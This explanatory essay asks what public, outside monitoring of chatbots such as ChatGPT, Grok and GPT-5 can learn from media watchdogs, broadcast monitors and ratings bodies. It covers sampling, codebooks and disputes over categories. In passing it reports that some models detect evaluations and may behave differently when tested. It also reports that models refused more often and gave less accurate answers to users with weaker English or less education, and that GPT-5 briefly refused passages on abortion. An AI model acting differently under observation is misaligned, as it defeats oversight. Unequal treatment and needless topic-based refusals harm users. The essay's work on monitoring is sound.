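# What public monitoring of chatbots can learn from media watchdogs, broadcast monitors and ratings bodies

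## What does it mean to monitor a chatbot from outside?

Public monitoring of chatbots means repeatedly questioning products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok after their release and publishing the results. The monitors work outside the companies, mostly at fact-checking charities, universities and public broadcasters. They do this mainly because chatbots reach many people. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans reported using AI to get news at least occasionally. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact ranks the reliability of chatbots alongside the accuracy of broadcast media as a matter of public interest. Outside groups have monitored film studios and broadcasters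 for about a century, and some of them gained credibility with the public.

In February 2026 Full Fact began a trial. Whenever its reporters were checking a false claim, they asked several chatbots' models a neutrally worded question about it, once before the fact check was published and again afterwards. One such claim was that Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, correctly answered that there was no ban, but falsely attributed to Mamdani a remark about Britain having lost its moral compass. When Full Fact repeated the question after publication, the remark was gone, but the new answer wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

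Someone who asked Grok once would have seen one of these answers and had no reason to suspect the other. A test on a single day would have caught one mistake, missed the other, and perhaps led to a report of an ongoing fault that had already disappeared. The company may have had both answers in its logs, but X did not respond when Full Fact asked about Grok's errors. A researcher who took an interest a month later could not have retrieved the first answer, because Grok can't be queried as it was a month earlier.

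Two answers are still very little evidence. Grok may have found the fact check online, the company may have changed something, or the difference may have been chance. To tell these explanations apart, a monitor needs to ask the same question many times at short intervals. Full Fact has since begun asking a fixed set of questions every day. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) covers the first ten weeks.

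### What sits between the model and the user

A chatbot is a product, and the language model is one part of it. The model is a trained program that writes a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random from a range of likely continuations. The same question can therefore produce different replies even when nothing has changed. People normally use the model through a chat interface (the website or app). Software connects to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a monitor's program send thousands of questions automatically.

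Metaxa and Engler give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT whether they are eligible to vote in their state's primary election. Other parts of the product may affect the reply as well as the model. A system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, goes in ahead of the question and can set the tone or require caution about elections. A memory feature may supply details from earlier chats, including where the user lives. A filter, often a separate and smaller model, checks the question and can block or change it. If the product has web search, the reply also depends on what the retrieved pages contained that day. Another filter may check the finished text before the user sees it.

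A refusal is an answer that declines all or part of a request, and it can come from more than one part of the system. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, distinguish safeguards built into the model from separate filters that keep text from reaching the user. An outsider sees only the result and can rarely tell which layer produced it. The API may also bypass some of these layers, and both OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact's trial had not tested what most people use.

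### Testing, auditing and monitoring

Companies and government institutes test models before release, mainly to find out what the models can do and how dangerous they might be. These tests are valuable, but they take place under controlled conditions, and the results may not carry over to real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists several reasons. Outputs vary for the same input, and real users bring combinations of circumstances that testers did not anticipate. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test. In addition, a company can change the product the week after release, and the test results then describe a version that is no longer on sale.

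Audits with inside access go deeper than outside monitoring. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies using non-public material, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full reports, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues consider assessments of publicly accessible products valuable but insufficient. That seems right for their purposes, because asking a chatbot about voter ID can't reveal whether the company protects its models from theft. But the public has to take a confidential audit largely on trust, whereas anyone with an account can roughly check a monitor's results by asking its published questions again.

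Dai and colleagues use "audit" to mean testing from outside with no inside access, which is close to the opposite of what Brundage and colleagues mean by it. In both senses, an audit normally examines a system at one point in time. A well-known example is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters, working with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), assessed four chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Another is Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which covered six commercial chatbots.

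Longitudinal monitoring, by contrast, asks the same questions at regular intervals, keeps every answer and has no planned end. It differs from auditing by degree, since researchers sometimes repeat an audit a year or two later. Dai and colleagues credit such repeats with results such as lower error rates on darker skin in commercial facial recognition. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes an in-between case, a project that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily, but only from July to November 2024. The gaps between rounds should be shorter than the changes one hopes to catch. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous automated checks to run between the deep examinations.

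Companies also monitor their own products, and they have a large advantage over outsiders because they hold the real conversations. Rao and colleagues count any measurement after release as monitoring, from whether the service stays up to whether it promotes human flourishing, and much of that is work only the operator can do. But the company also chooses the standard and decides what to publish. Anthropic, for instance, has released the automated evaluation it uses to measure the political even-handedness of its Claude models. To the company's credit, others can rerun it, but the test still uses Anthropic's definition of even-handedness. Metaxa and Engler conclude from two decades of research on social media that outsiders cannot rely on technology companies to keep handing over the data.

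### The older institutions

Media watchdogs judge broadcasts and newspapers by standards they set themselves, and publicise the failings. In the United States, Accuracy in Media has done this from the right since 1969 and Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting from the left since 1986. The Parents Television Council counted swearing, sex and violence in programmes that children might see. Watchdogs usually have no power except publicity, and they usually start with a conviction about what is wrong. This conviction gives them energy and attracts an audience, but it also gives opponents an obvious reason to doubt their choice of examples.

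Broadcast monitoring services record what is aired and mostly leave others to judge it. BBC Monitoring has listened to foreign stations since 1939, transcribing and translating their broadcasts for governments and newsrooms. The Vanderbilt Television News Archive in Nashville has recorded the American networks' evening news since 1968. Commercial services do similar work for firms that want to know when a programme mentions them. Much of the later argument about what television showed depends on these organisations' recordings.

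Ratings bodies give the public labels that are quick to read. The British film industry set up what is now the British Board of Film Classification in 1912, and the American games industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994. Both mainly tell people which ages a title is suitable for. The company NewsGuard rates news websites for reliability, and it now tests chatbots too. A ratings body has to decide on every title submitted to it, even the difficult ones, so it needs rules that let both parents and producers predict its decisions.

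These institutions differ, but they share a method that social scientists call content analysis. Suppose someone wants to know how violent evening television is. They can't watch everything, so they choose a sample, perhaps one week's programmes on the largest channels. They choose a unit to count, such as a programme, a scene or a single blow. They write a codebook, a set of definitions and rules for deciding whether slapstick, a threat or an earthquake counts as violence. Then they hire coders to watch the sample and apply the codebook. If two coders working separately classify the same scenes differently, the codebook is too vague or the coders need more training. Each of these choices can change the final figure, so the claim that "violence on television has doubled" means little unless one knows what the coders counted.

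The same four elements appear in work on chatbots. In the broadcasters' study, the sample was more than 3,000 answers to news questions, and the coders were professional journalists. The toolkit the BBC/EBU team issued alongside it resembles a codebook, and its categories of failure include an inappropriate tone and, separately, an over-confident one. The unit matters as much as it does for television. An answer with three false statements counts as one failure if the unit is the answer and three if the unit is the statement.

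### Where the comparison with broadcasting fails

Apart from regional editions, a television programme is the same for everyone who watches it. Anyone can record it, and two people who disagree about it can replay the recording. Content analysis developed around material of this kind. A chatbot's answer, however, does not exist until somebody asks for it, so the monitor has to elicit the answers it measures, and the range of possible questions is practically unlimited.

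Chatbot monitors do have a considerable advantage over broadcast monitors, because they can run controlled experiments. They can repeat a prompt with one word changed, whereas no broadcast monitor could ask the BBC to reread a bulletin that way. Dai and colleagues, for example, gave DeepSeek, a Chinese model, the same passages in English and in Chinese.

Metaxa and Engler sum up the difficulties in four properties: chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised. These properties are hard to dispute, even though both writers have a stake in the matter. They argue for longitudinal monitoring and describe AI Watchman, the system Dai and colleagues built, as their own project.

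*Dynamic* means that the answers change, partly by chance, partly because the web pages behind them change, and partly because companies adjust models and system prompts without always announcing it. AI Watchman recorded one such change. The system instructs each model to repeat passages from Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records the refusals. Encyclopaedia prose has little objectionable in its style, so a refusal is probably a response to the subject. In early September 2025, while Texas legislators were working on a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing passages on that subject. A week later the refusal rate was back to normal.

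Metaxa and Engler say that this cannot prove a causal link. The results also need careful reading because the counts are small. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, and the 3,121 passages fall into 52 categories, or about 60 each. An even spread would put only one or two refusals in each category, so a handful more would make a visible jump. Dai and colleagues describe the rounds as biweekly, while Metaxa and Engler describe them as weekly. A monitor that asks once a fortnight has an even chance of missing a change that lasts seven days.

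*Ephemeral* means that the answers vanish. The AI summary above Google's search results disappears when the user closes the page, as does a ChatGPT conversation if the user isn't logged in. Subscribers may keep a history, but the company holds it. A historian can ask Vanderbilt for a recording of what American viewers heard about Vietnam on a given evening in 1970, but someone who wants to know what chatbots told voters before an election can recover only the answers that somebody collected at the time.

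The third property, *embedded*, refers to the layers described above. Unlike a film, which is the same in any cinema, a model can behave differently in two products if their filters or search tools differ, and a phone may run a smaller model than the website does. A monitor's finding therefore applies to a particular product on a particular date, and may not hold for other products that advertise the same model.

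*Personalised* is probably the most awkward of the four for anyone who wants to monitor chatbots the way broadcasts are monitored. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, and most of its large competitors have since followed. These features can carry a user's job, location and preferences from one conversation into the next. Users get different treatment even without memory. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which models gave less accurate information, and refused more often, when the user had weaker English or less education. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* says of an earlier BBC test that two people who ask the same question may get entirely different responses. A monitor that uses a new account sees the responses a new user would get, which may differ from those most regular users get.

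## How did media monitors come to be believed?

A monitor's allies tend to believe its figures anyway, so their praise is weak evidence of credibility. Acceptance by a broadcaster, a government or a political opponent is better evidence, especially when the figures are unwelcome. Such evidence is limited, and some of the best comes from a study of television violence funded by the American television industry.

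### The National Television Violence Study

In 1993 Paul Simon, a Democratic senator from Illinois, challenged the television industry to appoint an independent monitor of violence in its programmes, and offered to try to hold off legislation in return. The Los Angeles Times' *A New Effort Under Way to Define Violence on TV* (1994) reports that cable and broadcast executives, adversaries for years, chose separate monitors. The four big networks hired the Center for Communication Policy at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for $500,000 a year. The National Cable Television Association committed $3.3 million over three years to a larger project, the National Television Violence Study.

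The cable money went to Mediascope, a non-profit that encouraged Hollywood to treat violence more responsibly. Mediascope coordinated researchers at four universities, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara. The project also had an oversight council, with representatives of 18 organisations in medicine, law, public health, research and entertainment (Biocca, Brown and colleagues, 1997, *Assessment of Television's Anti-Violence Messages*). The industry also had a say in the design. Before coding began, the researchers took their draft definitions to a meeting with television executives and producers in Austin, and they planned five more.

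This arrangement was risky because a funder that helps write the definitions may write them to exclude the problem. An oversight council also protects researchers less than a contract that guarantees their right to publish. The researchers' findings are better evidence of their independence. They found violence in most programmes three years in a row, and their last report included unfavourable findings about cable channels as well as the networks.

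*National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) drew programmes at random over 20 weeks until it had filled a "composite week", a full week's schedule from six in the morning to eleven at night on the 23 most-watched channels. A single actual week, though simpler to record, might have contained a run of war films or a major sporting event. The first year's sample came to 2,693 programmes and about 2,500 hours. To avoid the same problem, the UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *UCLA Television Violence Report* examined every series on the broadcast networks and covered each regular programme at least four times in a season.

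The Santa Barbara researchers found it hardest to agree on a definition of violence. After long debate, they defined it as physical force, or a credible threat of it, intended to harm a living being, according to the UCSB Department of Communication's *UCSB Researchers Help Change the Way Television Violence is Viewed*. Earlier researchers, the best known being George Gerbner, had mostly counted violent acts. Jeff Cole, who ran the UCLA study, complained that such counts treated a pinch and a decapitation as equal. By one count, he said, a retrospective of the comedy show *Laugh-In* was the most violent programme of the year.

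Both teams therefore looked at context. At Santa Barbara the smallest unit was an interaction between one perpetrator and one target, involving one type of act. If a robber threatened a guard, shot him and then shot a second guard, the coder recorded three interactions. For each scene, coders noted whether anyone rewarded or punished the violence, how bloody it was and whether it was meant to be funny. They also judged whether the programme as a whole had an anti-violence message. The film *South Central* contains a great deal of violence but counted as an anti-violence film under these rules.

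In the third year, 56 undergraduates did the coding at Santa Barbara. Each had about 40 hours of classroom instruction and 20 hours of laboratory practice, then worked alone. The researchers tested the coders' consistency 20 times by having them classify the same programmes separately, and calculated a score for each question. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the typical score was 0.93 for the weapon used and 0.91 for whether the story justified the violence, but only 0.74 for whether a character was good or bad and 0.70 for how much pain the victim showed. Coders also had trouble deciding where one interaction ended and the next began. In a typical test, only 68 percent of them came within a fifth of the most common count of interactions. The share of programmes containing any violence was therefore much more reliable than the total number of violent acts.

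The first report came out in February 1996. The Spokesman-Review's *Television Violence ‘Harmful’* gives the report's main findings: 57 percent of programmes contained violence, perpetrators went unpunished 73 percent of the time, and 58 percent of violent interactions showed no pain. Only 4 percent of violent programmes had an anti-violence theme. The finding about pain depends on one of the judgements on which coders were least consistent. Readers could know this only because the researchers published the coders' consistency scores.

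Over three years the team found violence in 60 percent of roughly 10,000 programmes. Kunkel, a member of the team, told a Senate committee in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* (2007) that the measures had varied by no more than a percent or two from year to year. This slightly understates the change, because the overall share of violent programmes rose from 57 percent in the first year to 61 percent in the third. *Study* (Dougherty, 1998), a press release from Santa Barbara, reported that the number of violent prime-time programmes on the broadcast networks had risen by 14 percent, and that their share had also grown on basic cable.

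### Who believed the violence studies?

The networks' own monitor, at UCLA, had meanwhile reported that violence on network television was declining. Walsh (1998), in *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children’s TV Shows*, pointed out the conflict with the Santa Barbara study. The networks had paid for the UCLA study, and its findings were more favourable to them, but the two teams were measuring different things. UCLA's students flagged programmes that might be a problem and senior staff then decided, whereas the Santa Barbara coders recorded every act that met the definition. The teams could therefore disagree without either having bent its results to please a sponsor.

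UCLA's work found admirers outside the industry. The Christian Science Monitor's *TV's Look at Itself* commended the networks for funding an audit "over which they had no control". According to the UCLA Center for Communication Policy's *1997 Television Violence Report* (1997), President Bill Clinton praised the second report at a joint press conference with the centre's director, and his election opponent, Bob Dole, called it "a study in courage". It is uncommon for both sides of a presidential campaign to endorse the same media research, though this is the centre's own account, and neither candidate had much to lose by approving of a report on television violence in an election year.

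The National Association of Broadcasters had more at stake. When the cable-funded team published its last report, the association's spokesman, John Earnhardt, argued that most television violence was on pay cable and asked why violent crime was falling if the researchers were right about its effects. Without disputing the coders' counts, he challenged the step from what is on the screen to what it does to viewers, which was the weakest part of the case. The coders had looked for features that earlier experiments linked with aggression, but coding programmes can't show that watching them made anyone more aggressive.

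The first reports made cautious claims about television's effects. Reason's *Missing Links* (1996), from a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for regulation, accepted that the UCLA and Santa Barbara teams had both found plenty of violence, but stressed their admissions that television does not affect all viewers alike. The UCLA researchers had warned against ever calling television a sufficient cause. By 1998, however, the Santa Barbara team wrote that its study "shows conclusively" that television violence is likely to contribute to the learning of aggression. Kunkel later told senators that such violence "significantly increases violence in our society". He was also drawing on decades of other research and may have been right, but the content analysis had not established it.

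### Counting women in the news

The Global Media Monitoring Project has no large sponsor with an interest in the result, but many of its coders are campaigners. WACC, an international organisation for communication rights, coordinates it. Every five years since 1995, teams around the world have coded a single day's news, recording, among other things, whether the people in each story are women or men, what role they play, and who reported it. The project's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025) lists women's organisations, feminist groups, academics, students, journalists' unions and faith-based groups among the participants. All use the same coding tool for newspapers, radio, television and news websites.

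In 2025 women made up 26 percent of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, and 29 percent on news websites, according to WACC's *GMMP 2025*. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Global Report* (2025) puts the rise over thirty years at nine percentage points, but the figure has barely changed in the last 15 years, according to UN Women's *Half the world, only a quarter of the news* (2025). The *Global Report* also found that only two stories in a hundred covered gender-based violence.

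UN Women endorses the Global Media Monitoring Project, but it is also a partner in the project. A better reason to believe the figures is that the main category leaves little room for opinion. A feminist campaigner and a newspaper editor will nearly always agree on whether the minister in a story is a woman, even if they would never agree on whether the story treats her fairly. The shared codebook also limits how far an enthusiastic volunteer can skew the data. The project's *GMMP 2025 UK National Report* also lists the monitors and the media they covered in an annex, so critics can find out who did the coding.

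The sample is much weaker than the codebook. The 2025 monitoring day was 6 May, when India and Pakistan were close to war. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the tensions shaped that day's news and the visibility of women in it. According to the Pakistan Press Foundation's *Women Reporters’ Share in Pakistan’s Media Falls to 4%, Reports GMMP 2025*, women were 4 percent of the reporters, compared with 16 percent in 2020. The national report, as Dawn quotes it, attributes the data to "decades of institutional and societal factors". Those factors surely matter, but editors may have given the biggest story of the year to men who usually cover the military, and data from one day of cross-border shelling can't separate the two explanations.

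Portugal had no such crisis, yet The Portugal Post's *Women Losing Voice in Portuguese News* reports that women's share of people in the news fell from 34 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2025. The article treats this as the loss of a decade's progress. That may be right, but the comparison covers only two days of news. The world average is more reliable because a local crisis affects only a few of the 94 countries that The Portugal Post says took part. A story that dominated the news everywhere on the chosen day could still distort the average.

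### Timing politicians during elections

Election observers have to satisfy a more hostile audience, because they usually need an invitation from the government and may then criticize it in their report. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. Its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) sends missions to their elections, and a larger mission normally includes a media analyst with a team of local monitors. The *Guidelines on Media Analysis During Election Observation Missions* describe a method that European Union and Council of Europe missions also use.

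The team picks the main public and private channels and records them throughout the campaign, usually in the evening, when most people watch. The monitors use a stopwatch or software to measure how many seconds each candidate, party and government figure receives. They count the time a politician speaks separately from the time a journalist talks about the politician. They then mark the tone towards the politician as positive, neutral or negative. They do the same for newspapers, but measure column space instead of seconds.

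Measuring both airtime and tone helps correct for the weaknesses of each. A state channel could give the opposition half its political coverage but use all of it for attacks, which airtime alone would not reveal. Unequal airtime isn't always unfair either, since a president who is dealing with a flood belongs on the news. Tone is easier to dispute, because a presenter's raised eyebrow may seem hostile to one monitor and meaningless to another. The ACE Project's *Media Monitoring Methodology*, part of an online reference work on elections, says that content analysis also has a more basic limit, because it cannot show whether the coverage was accurate.

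ODIHR's missions publish on a timetable known in advance. They normally issue an interim report during the campaign, a preliminary statement the day after the vote, and a final report about two months later. Because the dates are fixed, observers can't hold back an awkward finding until the winner is known, or release it on the day it would most harm a candidate. The preliminary statement also comes out while people still care about the election, though the team has to finish its last figures in a hurry.

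Governments can still disagree with the findings. Russia has complained for years that ODIHR applies double standards. The method also leaves missions some discretion, so comparisons between countries need care. The guidelines describe themselves as "not definitive", and the OSCE's *Handbook on Media Monitoring for Election Observation Missions* concentrates on common principles and is not meant as a full technical manual. But the timings narrow the argument. A broadcaster that gave the president four times as much airtime as all the challengers together can defend the decision, but it would struggle to deny the ratio if the recordings exist.

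### BBC Monitoring

Users of BBC Monitoring have less to take on trust, since they only have to believe that a translation is accurate, whether or not the original broadcast was true. On 28 October 1962, when Radio Moscow announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles from Cuba, the BBC's monitors were among those translating the message as it came in. Governments needed the exact wording quickly, and had other people to advise them on whether Khrushchev meant it.

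Editors made this trust easier by labelling items in the service's published summaries as the text of a broadcast or as an excerpt, and by marking omitted passages. Anyone with a recording and a knowledge of the language could catch a mistranslation. The American government ran a similar service that exchanged material with the BBC's. The British government paid for most of BBC Monitoring's work for decades, but this was a much smaller handicap for a supplier of transcripts than it would have been for an organisation that published verdicts on foreign media.

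Monitors still have to judge what is important enough to report. If they translate angry editorials and skip weather forecasts, a reader of the summaries could conclude that a country's radio consists mostly of threats. The Vanderbilt archive avoids this problem for American network news by keeping whole newscasts.

### Do partisan watchdogs persuade anyone?

The Media Research Center, founded in 1987, joined Accuracy in Media on the right, and Media Matters, founded in 2004, joined Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR) on the left. Their methods don't divide by political side. Accuracy in Media has worked mainly by arguing over particular stories, in newsletters, in letters to editors and at media companies' shareholder meetings. FAIR also publishes counts, such as a 1989 study of 40 months of guests on the ABC programme *Nightline*, which found that about nine in ten of the American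 guests were men. The Media Research Center records network news and tallies favourable and unfavourable remarks. Media Matters posts clips and transcripts from conservative television and radio, often within hours.

A clip can be very effective because people can check it without having to trust the monitor that published it. In April 2007 Media Matters posted a recording and transcript of the radio host Don Imus making a racist remark about the Rutgers University women's basketball team. Imus apologised, and CBS dismissed him about a week later. But the clip couldn't show how often he talked like that, or whether hosts Media Matters preferred had said comparable things, so a listener could accept the quotation and still reject the broader accusation.

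Even a monitor that counts statements has to choose which ones to include, and readers may not notice that choice. In its studies of how the networks cover presidents, the Media Research Center has typically counted only remarks that express a judgement, leaving out neutral statements and comments from partisans. Suppose a newscast contains 100 statements about the president, of which 80 are neutral, 18 critical and 2 favourable. The centre would rate the coverage 90 percent negative, although only 18 percent of the statements were critical. The centre describes this rule in its reports, but more people see the headline figure than the rule.

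The Parents Television Council had a similar difficulty with its reputation. Its president, L. Brent Bozell, also founded the Media Research Center. The Banner, a church magazine, reported that the council had analysed 443 hours of children's programmes and found 7.86 violent incidents an hour, compared with 4.71 in its earlier study of prime time. The university researchers had also singled out children's cartoons as a particular risk, so the finding had some academic support. Yet when the council campaigned to change the television ratings, a commentary in HuffPost called it a "controversial and aggressive anti-media advocacy group" and pointed to its conservative allies.

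Direct evidence on who believes these groups is scarce, but research on related questions suggests that people's trust in monitors depends partly on their own politics. In a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, 70 percent of Republicans thought that fact-checkers tended to favour one side, compared with 29 percent of Democrats. A complete recording can establish what a presenter said, but people may still disagree about whether it was fair. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same news reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group thought the coverage was biased against its own side.

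### Which practices earned the most trust?

None of these cases isolates one practice from the others, so ranking the practices is partly a matter of judgement. The evidence is strongest for keeping complete records. People accepted the Imus recording whatever they thought of Media Matters, and governments relied on BBC transcripts without needing the BBC's opinion of the speaker. A complete record also lets a sceptic look for what the monitor passed over, which a collection of damning clips doesn't.

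Representative samples are the next most important factor, because people who distrust partisan watchdogs often distrust how they choose their examples. The broadcasters had every reason to accuse the cable-funded researchers of picking bad nights, but a random sample spread over 20 weeks left little basis for that charge. Published codebooks matter almost as much. Without one, campaigners in 94 countries could not produce figures that anyone could sensibly combine. A codebook doesn't guarantee agreement, however, and two careful teams with different rules reached different conclusions about the same networks.

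Modest claims probably rank fourth among the reasons media monitors came to be believed. There is little evidence for this, but it is unusually direct. A magazine hostile to regulation accepted the violence studies' counts along with their caveats, and broadcasters criticized the one claim that went beyond the counts. It is harder to credit repetition with winning trust. Repeating the count of women in the news produced a thirty-year trend, but each count covers only one day every five years, so the weakness of the sample is repeated too.

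Reported agreement between coders did the least to persuade the public. Clinton, Dole and Earnhardt showed no interest in the coders' reliability scores, and few newspaper readers would have understood them. Other researchers need the scores to tell whether a surprising result reflects the programmes or the people who coded them.

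## What happened when the categories were disputed?

### Gerbner and the American networks

George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, began counting violence on American network television in the late 1960s, at first for a presidential commission. His team then published a new count almost every year. The networks mostly accepted that his coders had followed their instructions, but objected to the instructions themselves.

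Gerbner counted as violence any physical force that hurt or killed someone, or any threat of such force that compelled someone to act. He included accidents, natural disasters and comedy if the harm was credible within the story, so a comic fall that broke a man's leg counted but a clown's empty threat did not. CBS ran a rival count that left out accidents, disasters and comic violence. Its research chief, David Blank, made the case against Gerbner in *The Gerbner Violence Profile* (1977).

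Blank argued that a violence total that includes earthquakes and slapstick misleads the public, because parents and senators who worry about television violence are not thinking of those. Gerbner's team replied that fiction contains no real accidents, because a writer decides who gets hurt. If the victims are usually women, the old or the poor, viewers may learn something about who is vulnerable. The team added that humour can be an effective way of making violence acceptable.

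Both arguments are good, but they answer different questions. Gerbner wanted to know what television teaches about power, so it made sense to include accidents. The networks' critics in Congress wanted to know how much brutality children were watching. Newspapers reported Gerbner's figures as if they answered the second question, and the networks had some reason to complain. Later research also gave the networks some support on comedy. The British psychologist Barrie Gunter reported in *Dimensions of Television Violence* (1985) that viewers thought cartoon violence mild even when there was a great deal of it. Violence that viewers find mild may still affect them, however.

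The rival counts also differed because Gerbner and CBS separated incidents and sampled programmes differently. In a bar fight, Gerbner's coders counted a new violent act whenever a new person joined in, whereas CBS counted a continuous fight as one incident. Gerbner usually sampled one week in the autumn, while CBS covered many weeks of prime time. Gerbner's team replied that larger samples gave similar results. Still, CBS's figures for the 1975–76 season fell, while Gerbner's index showed no comparable decline and then rose sharply in the autumn of 1976.

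The index itself made matters worse because it added together measures with different units. It was the sum of the percentage of programmes containing violence, twice the number of violent acts per programme, twice the number per hour, the percentage of leading characters involved in violence and the percentage involved in killing. If the figures were 80 percent, 5 acts per programme, 8 acts per hour, 60 percent and 10 percent, the index would be 80 + 10 + 16 + 60 + 10, or 176, a total with no unit. Two more acts per programme would raise it by four points, as much as if killers and their victims went from 10 to 14 percent of the leading characters, though nothing about television makes those changes equivalent. Gerbner's team described the index as a convenient illustration of trends and published the components separately so that sceptics could examine them instead, but most people saw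 only the total.

Nobody won this argument in the 1970s. In the 1990s, researchers funded by the cable industry avoided most of it by counting only acts intended to harm and by coding humour separately.

### Strikes on British television

The Glasgow University Media Group, a team of sociologists, recorded the news bulletins of the BBC and its commercial rival ITN in the first half of 1975. In *Bad News* (1976) and *More Bad News* (1980), they argued that the coverage of strikes was biased against workers. In their view, the bulletins were built around one explanation of Britain's industrial troubles, that workers kept stopping work, and included rival explanations such as poor management or low investment only in fragments. They were not accusing reporters of lying or taking orders from employers.

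One of the group's examples was a January 1975 speech by Harold Wilson, the prime minister, about avoidable stoppages in the car industry. Wilson had addressed managers as well as workers. The group argued that over successive bulletins the story became a warning to workers alone.

ITN gave its scripts for the period to Martin Harrison, a professor of politics at Keele University, who compared them with what the group had published. In *TV News: Whose Bias?* (1985), he argued that the scripts contained much more of the unions' case than a reader of *Bad News* would suppose, and that the group had picked quotations that suited its thesis. Other people could check these claims because they concerned particular sentences in particular bulletins.

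Greg Philo, a member of the group, replied in *Whose News?* (1987) that Harrison's scripts covered only ITN, so they didn't challenge the half of the evidence that came from the BBC. The scripts also left out the pictures, and some of the strongest criticism of the coverage was visual. In 1977 a government committee on broadcasting chaired by Lord Annan had cleared the broadcasters of deliberate bias but called their industrial coverage inadequate in some respects. It complained that television showed managers calmly at their desks and shop stewards on picket lines, a contrast that a script wouldn't reveal.

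Philo also objected that Harrison had tested a claim the group hadn't made. Ten bulletins about a rail strike, for example, might each open with stranded commuters, discuss when the trains will run again, and include one sentence on the union's pay claim. Someone counting mentions would correctly find the union's case in all ten, while someone looking for the explanation that organises each story would, also correctly, not find it in any.

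Harrison's recount was still worth doing, because it challenged the group's specific claims about who said what, the claims a monitor has least excuse for getting wrong. But it came out ten years after the broadcasts, when many sociologists already taught *Bad News* as an established result and many broadcasters had dismissed it, and it changed few minds on either side. No number of scripts could have established how much of a strike report should be about the strike's causes. The group also compared the coverage with official strike statistics and found that some industries with many stoppages got little airtime, but a news editor could fairly answer that a bulletin isn't supposed to be a statistical sample of strikes.

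### France and CNews

A similar dispute in France went to court. Vincent Bolloré, a billionaire with conservative Catholic views, controls CNews, a rolling news channel that critics compare to Fox News. In 2025 it was the most watched of the country's four main news channels, according to *Bolloré’s CNews gives far-right a bullhorn as French presidential election looms* (Rose and Stargardter, 2026).

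French broadcasters must time politicians' appearances and send the figures to the regulator, Arcom. Each party's share must broadly reflect recent election results and opinion polls, a requirement that Rose (2026), in *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules*, calls almost unique in Europe. As with the stopwatch method used by election observers, there is little room to dispute the figures. But the rule didn't count remarks by commentators who weren't politicians, which excluded nearly everyone on CNews, where panels of commentators fill much of the schedule. A channel could give each party its exact share and still let commentators argue for one side during the rest of the day.

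Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation based in Paris, complained about this in November 2021. The regulator, Arcom, refused to act, arguing that only politicians' airtime mattered. RSF went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and largely won. In *Association Reporters sans frontières* (2024), the court held that Arcom had misapplied the law and must consider the range of opinion among everyone who appears on air. It gave Arcom six months to reconsider the complaint.

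Several associations asked for something close to labelling each commentator as left or right and timing how long they spoke at 14 television and radio services, including the public France 2 and France Inter. They wanted airtime for presenters, columnists and guests to match the weight of each school of thought in French society. Blocman (2025) explains in *Clarification of how ARCOM assesses pluralistic expression of schools of thought* that the Conseil d'État ruled in July 2025 that Arcom could not classify people other than politicians by their presumed opinions. Arcom has to judge the output as a whole, over a long enough period, and look for an obvious and lasting imbalance.

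The court was probably right, even though the ruling made measurement harder. Philippe Bilger, a former magistrate, appeared regularly on CNews as a conservative pundit and says he agreed with 90 percent of what he heard there. He also criticised Israel's conduct in Gaza and defended the judges who convicted the former president Nicolas Sarkozy. A coder who had filed Bilger under "right" would have counted those remarks for the wrong side. Many people would also dislike a state body keeping a list of commentators' politics. (CNews dropped Bilger in January 2026. "I realised there was only one accepted line of thought," he told Rose and Stargardter.)

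In November 2025 RSF published its own study of the four news channels and accused CNews of evading the speaking-time rule by putting left-wing politicians on at night, when few people watch. Arcom replied that it had found no such evasion. Its own review of politicians' airtime in the first quarter of 2025 had found no significant breach at CNews. When France 2 broadcast a documentary that used RSF's figures, Arcom found no breach of the rules on honesty but said the programme should have told viewers the figures were disputed (Arcom, *The programme ‘Complément d’enquête’, shown on 27 November 2025*, 2026).

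Total speaking time cannot show whether a channel has scheduled a party's appearances when few people are tuned in. If a party gets ten of the hundred hours that a channel gives to politicians, but nine of the ten come after midnight, hardly anyone hears it. Arcom accepts that timing matters. In June 2026 it served notice on the public broadcaster Radio France for much the same thing. Electron Libre reports that nearly 60 percent of the far-right National Rally's speaking time on France Inter, and over 70 percent on France Info, fell between midnight and 5.59 in the morning. The argument about CNews's nights was therefore mostly about facts. If both sides published the time and length of each appearance, anyone could find where their figures differed.

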